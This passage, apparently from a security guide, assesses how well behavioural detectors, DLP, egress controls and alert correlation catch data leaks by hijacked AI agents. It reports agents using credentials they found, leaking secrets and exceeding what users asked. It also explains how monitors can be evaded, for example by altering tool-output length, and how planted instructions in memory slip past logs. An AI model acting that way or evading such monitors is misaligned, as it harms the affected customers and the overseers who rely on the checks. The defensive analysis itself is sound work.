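The arithmetic above uses one invented incident, but *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned baseline on hundreds of runs. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, built one agent that directs patients to clinic departments and another that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. TraceAegis needs only the tool calls and results recorded at a gateway, not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

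1. **Find the order.** TraceAegis gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any harmless run and adjusting until all runs agree. The clinic agent fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks for suitable departments, and then calls each department's tool. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might need orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order, so both tools end up on the third level.
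2. **Split the runs.** TraceAegis cuts this patient's run into two units. Both begin with the keywords and the recommendation, but one ends with orthopaedics and the other with psychiatry. A later patient with a new combination of departments will not cause an alarm merely because the whole sequence is new.
3. **Write the conditions.** A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules that use the same tools, so that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
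4. **Check new runs.** TraceAegis raises an alarm if a unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions hold.

Under its instructions for the last step, the language model matches two sets of conditions if a single pair of items has a similar meaning, and it ignores extra items. This leniency avoids false alarms over wording, but it could also let through a request that adds something harmful to a familiar one. When merging rules, the model is instructed to drop conditions that appear in few runs, so a rare but legitimate case may later raise a false alarm.

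### Results, and the missing false-positive rate

For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent used its tools in an unfamiliar and malicious way, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. In the other half, it used its tools in a familiar order but with the wrong logic, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

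The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that were correct), detection rates and accuracy, but not the false-positive rate, which can be calculated from the other figures. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs with a precision of 96.7%, which implies about 10 false alarms. The published accuracy of 96.5% matches a test with 300 harmless runs, (289 + 290)/600. Including all 1,300 harmless runs would have given (289 + 1,290)/1,600, or 98.7%. The false-positive rate is therefore 10/300, or 3.3%.

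The paper does not describe how it divided the runs. The other 1,000 harmless runs presumably supplied the baseline. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), an audit of eleven such evaluations, also puts the share of abnormal runs in this test at about half. The same calculation reproduces nine of the ten published accuracy figures, and the tenth, for Qwen3 in the clinic, is off by 0.3 percentage points.

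| Model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 15.7% | 86.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7% | 8.7% | 93.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 7.7% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 7.0% |

The 3.3% false-alarm rate is among the best results in the table. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, and the same model had twice the rate on purchasing. At 40 sessions a day, a 3.3% rate would mean a false alarm from the support agent on most days, and when attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false. All five models are old, so a current one might do better.

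Liu and colleagues also tested the same models without the learned rules. DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 233 of the abnormal clinic runs with about 15 false alarms, so adding the rules improved both figures. On the purchasing runs, the rules raised the number caught from 227 to 280 but also raised false alarms from about 12 to 21. Splitting the runs into units mattered most. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 raised about 146 false alarms on the 300 harmless clinic runs, because the rules mixed several departments together. A product that compares whole sequences could raise similar false alarms for any agent whose steps can occur in a different order.

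In tests on the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 abnormal runs whose steps were in an unfamiliar order, whichever model it used. Runs with a familiar order but wrong logic were harder to detect, and it caught between 64 and 130 of those 150, depending on the model.

The researchers then tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities. This agent gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies the result and writes a report, always in that order. The company's red team, which attacks its own systems to test them, planted instructions that made the agent write the report before verifying the result, or run a script where it would normally follow a link. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 anomalies (94.3%). It also detected 14 malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses, but the paper does not give the total number of malicious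 instructions.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of real-world performance. The agent was real, but the attacks took place in a sandbox, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the agent's ordinary work. The agent also followed a fixed five-stage process, which is about as easy to learn as an agent's behaviour can be. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, which someone has to prepare. TraceAegis would catch the support agent's theft because the query is unfamiliar, but it doesn't measure size, so it could miss an oversized email sent in the usual order.

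### Detectors that need no history of the agent

A detector trained on many agents could monitor a new one immediately. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs from five fields, including programming and web browsing, inserted an error into each, and had a language model continue from there. They used the resulting collection of 63,484 runs, half of them normal, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise a faulty run and identify the step where it went wrong.

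TrajAD reached a precision of 82.9% and a detection rate of 82.5%, compared with 79.1% and 69.0% for the same model before training. If these figures refer to the faulty runs, about 17% of normal runs caused a false alarm, though the paper's combined F1 score does not quite fit that reading. TrajAD identified and described the faulty step correctly in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. The faults are mistakes, such as wrong tool arguments, pointless loops and carrying on after the task is finished. None is an attack, so the results are little evidence of how well TrajAD would detect theft. TrajAD is designed to let an agent return to the step before the error and try again, which can fix a bad plan but cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

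TrajAD also did well on a field that its creators had left out of training, but those runs came from the same source and contained errors made in the same way. In a harder test, Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors of hijacked agents on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. The detectors gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless one 47% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same designs reached 74% to nearly 100% when trained on AgentDojo. The best ones had learned quirks of how each benchmark's creators generated the text.

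A monitor called AlignmentCheck did much better, at 93%, without training on either benchmark. It has a language model read the user's request and the steps taken so far, then judge whether the newest step departs from what the user wanted. Its baseline is in effect what the agent should do rather than what it usually does. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 4% of the harmless ones. On AgentDrift, it flagged 87% of the hijacked runs and 31% of the harmless ones, some of which are deliberately difficult. Meta, which developed the monitor, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so the better result on that benchmark may be optimistic.

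All these tests used staged or synthetic runs. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, between 16% and 86% of the test samples were attacks or anomalies, a far larger share than an office would see. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic runs and raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. A company should therefore measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before relying on any of these detectors.

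### Too little history

A new agent has no baseline. After one day and 40 emails, the calculation used for the customer table gives an upper limit of about 7% instead of 0.36%. Lowering the limit below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emails, or 75 days at that rate.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they hold only if unusual but harmless events are spread evenly over time, and many recur on particular dates. Three weeks may not include the end of a month. If the agent sends a bulk report on that day, a baseline of 840 ordinary emails won't show that the report is normal.

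A short history also makes the alarm threshold unreliable. *Skynet* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from harmless runs and sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of their scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of harmless runs should raise an alarm. But with 300 calibration runs, the threshold depends on the three highest scores, so one unusual run can move it a lot.

Until there is enough history for a baseline, a company can check the agent's activity against a written list of the tables, tools and recipients it is supposed to use. Whoever built the agent should be able to write that list in an afternoon, and the check would have caught the support agent's query on the first day.

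### Changes after an update

A baseline describes one version of an agent and its tools. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes several ways tools change: developers may rename a tool without changing how it works, change how it works without renaming it, merge two tools, or split one. Renaming causes false alarms, and merging or splitting disrupts the learned order of tool calls. A change in behaviour under the same name is harder to detect, since a check on names alone will accept whatever the tool now does.

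In Ben Naim's example, a support agent begins to read a table called customer_contracts_v2 two days after the data team renamed it from customer_contracts. Ben Naim would record the event and update the baseline without alerting anyone. That is reasonable if the company's change log lists this table. If the detector allows unusual reads just because some deployment happened that week, an attack in the same week could be mistaken for part of the deployment.

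Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned them. When every name was hidden, the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% for a model that reads tool sequences, and from 19.2% to 65.7% for a simpler detector. Hiding a fifth of the names at random during training largely solved this for the sequence model, keeping its rate between 5% and 7%. New tasks that used familiar tools had no measurable effect. A new type of support ticket should therefore cause far fewer false positives than a new tool.

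Adjusting the threshold only partly solves the problem. In a harder test on a new field of work and entirely new tools, Abbasi and colleagues reset the thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs. The simpler detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs, and the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) reports a simulation in which a threshold that adapted to change reduced the risk of failure from 1.3% to 0.6%. But the system intervened in 68% of runs, compared with 64% for a fixed threshold, and a support desk could not operate at either rate.

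A new language model can change an agent's behaviour even when the tools stay the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the same requests through the old and new versions and counting how often the outcome differs. Suppose the company replays 200 old tickets in a test environment and the new version chooses different tools on 14 of them. The difference is 7%, and somebody can read those 14 sessions before the release. The count misses changes within the same outcome, such as replies that become twice as long, so the company should compare sizes too. Agents also vary from run to run, so it is worth replaying the tickets twice through the old version to see how much of the 7% is ordinary variation.

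### Agents without a routine

The support agent does one job, but a coding or research agent may do something different in every session, so a novelty check on it will fire constantly. A company can estimate how often before turning the check on. The chance that the next action will be new is roughly the number of actions seen exactly once divided by the total number of actions observed. If a coding agent has run 10,000 commands and 1,800 of them occurred only once, about 18% of its future commands will be new. With 20 commands in a session, nearly every session would raise an alarm.

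An agent's commands differ from day to day, but broader features of its behaviour can be steadier. For example, it may always work in the same repositories and send data only to the same few services. A baseline of repositories and destinations would miss much detail, but an alarm would be some evidence of abnormal behaviour.

General-purpose agents can also act under identities other than their own. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) warns that they use keys they find in configuration files, logs and command-line sessions. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such keys, but Kaya and colleagues observed the same behaviour in their database trials. If an agent picks up an administrator's password, its next query appears under the administrator's account and may look normal there, so the detector has to follow the session rather than the account.

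### Leaks that resemble ordinary work

Suppose the support agent answers a ticket and includes another customer's balance in the reply. If it always looks up balances, the table it reads, the order of its actions, the message size and the recipient are all normal. Only a more specific feature, such as whether the record belongs to the person who wrote the ticket, would reveal the mistake. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a harmless script behaves so much like an agent that rules based on behaviour alone cannot tell them apart.

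Attackers can also control some features. Several of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which includes any planted instructions. Changing only that length reduced the share of attacks one detector caught from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent, but the result is a good reason to prefer features that an outsider cannot set directly, such as which tables the agent reads and where it sends data.

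### Bad habits learned as normal

A baseline records what an agent usually does, including its repeated mistakes. One example is the coding assistant that leaked passwords after failing to find its configuration file. Udinmwen reported in November 2026 that it had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and had leaked production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. The article carries a tag for a product from NordLayer, a security vendor, so the account may not be independent.

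If those ten sessions had been the observation period, reading whole configuration files would have become part of the baseline. A novelty check would not have flagged it from the second session onwards. A session in which the assistant read only the setting it needed might even have looked abnormal.

This behaviour may be common. On a personal blog, Roleke describes planting realistic secrets in six software projects, asking coding agents to help set the projects up, and recording everything the agents sent to their model providers. Every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. The test was small and the request invited the agents to look at configuration files, but developers routinely make such requests. El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in about a quarter of final answers with no attacker present, and those leaks would also become part of a baseline.

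Products sometimes leak secrets during normal operation. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports a finding by Apiiro, a company that sells security for agents. When a developer told the coding agent Claude Code not to ask again, it saved the approval in a settings file on the developer's machine, sometimes along with a secret. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in related files, chat transcripts and the repositories' histories. Saving an approval is normal behaviour for an agent, so no baseline would flag it.

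Observing an agent for longer does not correct a bad habit, because each repetition makes the habit look more normal. TraceAegis lets new runs add relations to the baseline but never remove any, so a habit, or an attack that happened during the observation period, stays until somebody deletes it and the system learns again. Letting old entries expire would remove a single attack, but not something the agent does every day.

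Someone who knows the agent's job should therefore review the baseline before the detector uses it. For the support agent, this means checking a handful of tables, tools and size ranges. Some rules should also apply regardless of the agent's past behaviour, such as a ban on sending passwords to a model provider. A DLP check at the gateway can enforce that ban from the first session if it recognises the format of the company's passwords and keys.

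## Which leaks each layer sees, and how alerts are joined

In his coverage table, Ben Naim rates five kinds of tool on each of the four routes by which data can leave. He rates only behavioural detection as effective on all four. He rates DLP and web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a company's web applications, as partly effective on tool calls and unable to detect leaks on the other three routes. He says CNAPPs and egress monitoring miss leaks on all four. None of these 20 ratings comes from a test. Measurements by other researchers support some, contradict a few, and don't settle most.

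### Checking the ratings

The best evidence is about tool calls. Ben Naim's rating of DLP as partly effective there looks about right, since NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the flows in its benchmark by comparing messages with the agent's log. Simpler DLP rules vary a lot in how many false alarms they raise. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a keyword filter that flagged no harmless requests to a shopping agent or an airline agent. The same filter flagged 98% to 100% of harmless requests to a financial assistant, because ordinary financial requests mention a blocked topic. Presidio, a tool that looks for actual personal data, flagged at most 2% of harmless requests, but it did no better than the keyword filter on rules that depend on what the agent did earlier.

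Ben Naim rates egress monitoring too harshly because he assumes that the destination is already approved, as in his example. The allowlist in *Silent Egress* stopped all 30 attempts to contact a domain not on it. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak support his view, because they sent data out through approved services.

The 96.3% figure that Liu and colleagues report for behavioural detection depends heavily on the benchmark. *Skynet* retested their system, TraceAegis, on three other benchmarks at a false-positive rate of 3.4%. TraceAegis detected 96.4% of the anomalies in one and 94.5% in another, but only 34.6% in the third, ATBench, which covers a wider range of attacks and failures. Skynet's own detector found 82.7% of the ATBench anomalies with 0.9% false positives. That detector did worse on indirect prompt injection because those runs look much like ordinary work, which is a serious weakness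 for a company worried about planted instructions. These rates may be optimistic, since the harmless runs came from different benchmarks than the anomalies, and a detector can score well by learning to tell the benchmarks apart.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, ran something close to a test of the whole table. They staged four attacks on agents that work on shared research computers. In three of them, an agent picks up planted instructions from a shared data file, a temporary folder or a compromised tool, and sends data out. In the fourth, one agent leaves data in a shared folder and another collects and sends it. The researchers then applied five defences to the same recordings:

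| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Network DLP | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing of file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 of 4 |
| Analytics on each agent separately | 0 of 4 |
| AEGIS, the researchers' own system | 4 of 4 |

AEGIS uses a kernel sensor to check each agent against a written profile of the files, destinations, tools and data volumes it may use. It also checks for links between agents. This is behavioural detection, but the profile describes what the agent should do, whereas ARMO's baseline describes what it usually does. The separate analytics seem closer to ARMO's approach, and they missed all four attacks. Li and colleagues explain that each agent in the fourth attack looked plausible on its own. The other three may have been missed because the attacks sent only 50 to 521 bytes each, too little to stand out by volume.

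When the researchers removed any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks, it missed exactly one of the four attacks, and with file-path rules alone it missed all four. This supports combining several checks. However, the same team designed the attacks, AEGIS and the simplified versions of its rivals, and four attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate. The false-positive test was also small. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions, but these came from only six workflows, so at 95% confidence the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% of workflows.

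The table below revises Ben Naim's ratings. "Measured" means researchers tested this kind of tool on this route or a close equivalent. "Argued" means the rating follows from how the tool works. "Unknown" means the tool might detect the leak, but its detection rate is unclear.

| Route | Web application firewall | DLP | CNAPP | Egress control | Behavioural detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer | Argued: misses it | Argued: finds copied records, often misses summaries | Argued: no alert, but tighter permissions limit the loss | Argued: misses it | Unknown: needs an unusual read |
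| External tool call | Argued: message size at most | Measured: 93.5% detected, 8% false positives | Unknown: runtime features lack published rates | Measured: stops unlisted domains. Argued: misses approved ones | Measured: 35% to 96% detected, about 3% false positives |
| Shared store | Argued: misses it | Unknown: would have to scan the store | Argued: finds stores with too many readers | Argued: misses internal writes | Measured: one staged attack, detected only by linking agents |
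| Hand-over to another agent | Argued: misses it | Unknown: would have to scan internal messages | Argued: misses the content | Argued: misses internal messages | Unknown |

Only four of the 20 cells contain a measurement, and three of those concern tool calls. The measurements also fit their cells imperfectly, because NeuroTaint tracks untrusted text and the behavioural tests cover many kinds of abnormal run besides theft. The hand-over route has no measured detection rate, even though El Yagoubi and colleagues found far more leaks in messages between agents than in final answers.

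The CNAPP column differs most from Ben Naim's. He rates CNAPPs as blind on shared stores, but these tools check configuration, which includes who can read a store. A scan can show that a wiki is open to the whole company before any agent writes customer data to it.

### Harmless programs that behave like agents

Even an effective behavioural detector needs evidence from other layers, because a harmless program can behave exactly like a harmful one. *Detecting Shadow AI*, by Canale and Soulis, demonstrates this with an experiment on finding AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. The experiment does not involve theft.

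Canale and Soulis distinguish a program's behaviour β (what it does) from its identity ι (the names of the software and the services it contacts). Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same β but different ι. A detector that uses only β must give both twins the same result, so if one is an AI agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

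To test this, the researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most of these kept a connection to a real AI service and regularly ran a harmless command. Three harmless copies ran the same scripts but contacted other services, such as the Python package index. Another six harmless programs did ordinary developer work. The researchers compared two behavioural rules with their own tool, Agent Detector. One rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell. The other applies the same test to any program. Agent Detector also identifies the service at the other end of the connection.

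| Detector | Agents found | Twins flagged | Other harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for interpreters | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Rule for any program | 10 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

These results count an agent as detected if it was found in most of five runs, all on one laptop. Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time. They had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same programs. Finding no false alarms among nine harmless programs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 28%.

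Connections to AI providers are also hard to identify, because several providers share network addresses with unrelated sites. Agent Detector therefore has to rely on the laptop's record of recent name lookups, which expires after one to five minutes, but it normally scans once an hour. In a separate test, 15 of 40 scans at random times detected an agent that connected only intermittently. Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay. The behavioural rules were simple, and Canale and Soulis accept that a detector using the timing and volume of traffic might tell some twins apart.

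A legitimate task could also look like the support agent's theft. Suppose a manager asks the agent for a summary of all enterprise customers. The agent reads the same table, gets the same 2,400 rows and sends an email of the same size. The two cases differ in who made the request and who received the email. The company's task system may record the requester, the mail tool can check the recipient, and a DLP check can identify whose details the email contains. The company has to connect this information to the behavioural alert to use it.

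### Joining alerts into one incident

Security teams call this alert correlation. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a typical case in which a phishing email leads to stolen credentials, unusual logins, a DLP alert and then a firewall alert. Each alert may look minor, but together they indicate an attack. Joining them can also reduce hundreds of alerts to one incident.

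The support agent's theft could produce five alerts: the CNAPP's low-severity warning about a connection, a DLP alert about the number of customers named, and behavioural alerts about the new table, the missing response and the large email. Software could join them as follows.

1. **Use a common format.** Each product has its own names for times, severities and accounts. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that converts them into one set of fields, adds details such as the account's role and permissions, and removes duplicates.

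2. **Match identifiers.** The session number is the best one to use. The behavioural alerts all carry session 4417, and so does the DLP alert if the mail tool passes the number on. The CNAPP may record only the machine and the time. The software then has to rely on clues such as those Zheng and colleagues use in AgentSight.

3. **Set a time window.** Ben Naim's most serious category requires at least three deviations by one agent within a short period. The support agent's theft takes ten seconds, but an agent that waits for a person's approval could pause for hours between reading the data and sending it. A window that lasts as long as the session avoids this problem.

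4. **Calculate a common score.** The software combines the alerts into one estimate of how likely the session is to be malicious. "High" in one product and "medium" in another cannot be added up, so the score should use each detector's measured error rates.

5. **Open one incident.** An analyst receives a single account of the ticket, the query and the email, in order. Deciding which incident to investigate first is a separate task, as *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) points out.

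When data leaks through a shared store, a session number can't link the write to the read, because the two agents work in different sessions. AEGIS links these events by file path instead, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set period. A company could do the same with wiki pages, although agents that legitimately share files would need exceptions. The period would also need to be long enough to cover slow leaks.

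*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) offers some evidence that joining alerts helps. It tested several methods on logs from administrative systems, production sessions and software containers. Among attacks that crossed two or more layers, a method that links events in a graph found 98%, a model of event sequences found 81%, and fixed signatures found 85% with thousands of false positives. The graph method found only 65% of attacks confined to one layer, but these were different attacks, so the gap between 98% and 65% does not measure the benefit of joining. The attacks tested included unverified software builds and logins at odd hours, so the percentages may not carry over to agents.

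In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe a system for investigating stolen credentials that cannot reach a verdict without evidence from at least two sources. They estimate that a typical security centre receives 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false, which makes such a rule appealing. However, the rule ignores any attack that only one source detects.

### What a second signal adds

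Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and one run in 100,000 is malicious, or one every ten days. A behavioural detector catches 96.3% of malicious runs and wrongly flags 3.3% of harmless ones. These are the rates calculated earlier for TraceAegis on the clinic agent. A second signal, such as a DLP rule on outgoing email, catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. The base rate and the second signal's rates are invented.

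The behavioural detector raises 10,000 × 0.033 = 330 false alarms a day. There is a real attack to detect only once every ten days, so about one alarm in 3,400 is real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more signals:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The number in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alarm is evidence of an attack. For the behavioural detector it is 96.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 29. The odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 99,999, so afterwards they are about 29 to 99,999, a probability of 0.03%. The second signal has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 1 = 80. If the two signals are independent among both harmless and malicious runs, their ratios multiply to about 2,330. The odds after both alarms are about 2,330 to 99,999, a probability of 2.3%.

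| Rule for raising an alarm | Malicious runs caught | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural detector alone | 96.3% | 330 | 0.03% |
| Second signal alone | 80% | 100 | 0.08% |
| Both, if independent | 77% | 3.3 | 2.3% |
| Both, if their false alarms overlap fully | 77% | 100 | 0.08% |
| Either, if independent | 99.3% | 427 | 0.02% |

Requiring both signals removes 99% of the behavioural detector's false alarms if the signals are independent. An analyst would still handle about 43 false alarms for each true alarm, and the company would miss almost a quarter of attacks. Alerting on either signal misses fewer than 1% of attacks but adds nearly 100 false alarms a day. A company can use both rules by sending an analyst the cases where both signals fire and keeping those where only one fires for later searches.

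Logarithms turn the multiplication into a score that software can add up. On a base-10 scale, the starting odds are −5, the behavioural alarm adds 1.5 and the second alarm adds 1.9. The total is −1.6, where zero means an attack is as likely as not. A third independent signal would need a likelihood ratio of about 43 to bring the score to zero. If the second signal does not fire, the odds are instead multiplied by 20/99, or about a fifth, which subtracts 0.7 from the score.

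The result depends heavily on the share of runs that are malicious. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, 70% of the cases in which both signals fired would be real. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the effect for a simple detector that ranks a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. With 2% of runs hijacked, it raises about 12 false alarms for each real one. With 0.1% hijacked, only 0.4% of its alarms are real. At the 2% rate, between 3.9% and 11.7% of alarms were real, depending on how many of the harmless runs were deliberately difficult.

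This calculation applies only to malicious runs. Accidental oversharing may be much more common, as it was in El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios. If so, most alarms about it could be correct, and the difficulty would be handling so many of them.

A company should also measure the second signal's false-positive rate on its own agents' traffic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for planted instructions in the text that tools return. The detectors flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless tool outputs. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, enough to interrupt 69.1% of tasks. Even if it caught every attack, its likelihood ratio per task would be only 1 ÷ 0.691, or about 1.4, so combining it with the behavioural alarm would barely change the odds of an attack.

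The figure of 3.3 false alarms a day also assumes that the software joins alerts from the same run. If it has no session numbers, it might instead join any two alerts within five minutes of each other. With the second signal's 100 false alarms spread evenly over the day, each behavioural alarm would then have about a 50% chance of matching one. The company would get roughly 165 false incidents a day instead of 3.3.

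### Why layers fail together

The most doubtful assumption in these calculations is that the two detectors' false alarms are independent. In the worst case, the behavioural detector also flags every harmless run that the second signal flags, and requiring both leaves 100 false alarms a day. Most companies will fall between independence and this worst case. If the second signal fires on 10% of the behavioural detector's false alarms instead of 1%, the company gets 33 false alarms a day. It can measure this share by running both detectors for a few days and counting how often they are wrong about the same run.

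An unusual but legitimate task is one cause of shared false alarms. Ben Naim treats three deviations by one agent as strong evidence of an attack, but a bulk report can cause all three, because it reads a new table, skips the usual response and sends a large email. If ten of the 10,000 daily runs are such reports, the rule produces ten false incidents a day. If the deviations were independent and each occurred in 3.3% of harmless runs, all three would coincide only about once every three days. A DLP rule that counts customers' names would probably fire on the same reports. The mail tool's recipient check would help more, because it should pass a report sent to the manager who requested it.

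Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found a similar problem with attacks on an agent's long-term memory. An attacker plants an instruction or address in the memory, and the agent later retrieves it and sends data out. A detector can look for a memory lookup followed by a send. But agents often look something up before they write an email, so across 13 models the rule flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real.

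Leong then added a check on the recipient, which flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Requiring both signals still flagged 45% of them. A check that flags every harmless outside email cannot separate those emails from theft, even if it uses different evidence from the first signal. Leong had recommended this combination in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the recommendation after the test. Comparing the recipient with the ticket's author, as in the support agent's session record, is more specific than checking only whether the address is outside the company.

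Layers that read the same log can all miss the same attack. In one of Leong's experiments, the memory lookup appeared in the tool-call log in all 80 successful attacks in which the agent retrieved the memory itself, but in none of the 141 in which the surrounding software inserted the memory into the prompt. Two detectors that read only this log would both miss the link between the planted memory and the email, although a mail gateway might still record that the email was sent. Comparing outgoing messages with what the agent has read would also fail if the log left out what it read. Companies can fix this gap because OpenTelemetry has a separate type of record for retrieval.

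If ten agents share one database account, entitlement analysis reports every permission that any of them has used, and the account's baseline treats a table read by one agent as normal for all ten. Giving each agent its own account solves this problem, unless an agent uses a password it has found, as some did in Kaya and colleagues' trials.

Several controls may also trust the same domain. If a company exempts Microsoft 365 from decryption, as Microsoft advises, the egress rule cannot check the full address of a request to Teams and the network DLP cannot read its contents. Counting these as two layers overstates the protection, because one exemption disables both. The exemption does not affect a check that runs inside the agent's software before encryption.

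Adding a signal that uses different evidence is therefore better than adding another detector that reads the same records. *AgentShield* (2026) plants decoys, such as fake tools and fake credentials, that an agent has no reason to use in ordinary work. The decoys detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o mini and all 125 on GPT-5 mini. They raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, all with GPT-4o mini. The support agent used a real table and the real mail tool, so its theft might not have touched a decoy unless the company had put a fake customer record in that table.

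The 485 runs are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%, which would mean 60 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless runs without an alarm. This company's agents complete that many runs in three days.

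## From alert to blocking

In the session record above, the support agent sends its email eight seconds after it queries the customer table. No analyst can read an alert and respond in that time, so the alert can only limit what happens next. If the agent spreads its 40 emails over an eight-hour day, it starts a session every 12 minutes. An analyst who stops the agent within ten minutes could prevent a second theft. The support manager noticed after forty minutes, which left time for about three more sessions.

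Slower routes give the company more time to respond. If the agent had written the records to a wiki page, somebody could have deleted the page before the wrong person opened it. The company can create a similar delay for email by having the mail tool hold unusual messages for a few minutes, which few customers would notice. Without such a delay, software has to stop the agent without waiting for a person.

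### Where software can stop the agent

| Point | What acts there | Effect of a wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the data | Database permissions, row limits, DLP masking | The agent cannot do the task, and the customer waits for a person |
| Before the tool call | A tool gateway or the agent's own software, using DLP rules or a baseline | The agent tries another way, or a draft waits for approval |
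| At the network edge | A firewall or proxy | The tool fails, often without a useful explanation, and other programs may fail too |
| Before the answer reaches the user | A DLP filter on the answer | The user gets a refusal or an answer with gaps |

Blocking the read protects against all four routes, because the agent cannot leak data it never received. Ben Naim would block outgoing messages at the tool, writes to shared stores at the write, and hand-overs at the delegation. For leaks in an answer, he proposes that an unusual query raise an alert or block the next tool call. But no tool call follows when the agent answers the user directly, so the company has to block the query itself or hold the answer.

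If the system holds the answer until the check is complete, users no longer see it appear word by word. Without the delay, the check can come too late, as it did in SearchLeak.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before they run. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it would block. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. In a test with 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, adding the second stage raised the share of missed attempts from 1.8% to 5.7%.

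Even if the system wrongly blocks only 0.4% of calls, a session with 100 calls has a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic makes this tolerable by telling the agent why the call was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person.

The check did worse on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) went through. The tasks in that test included deleting old code branches and restarting services, not stealing data. Only 160 of the test's 253 actions reached the reviewing model, so a company should check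 which actions its own rules exempt from review.

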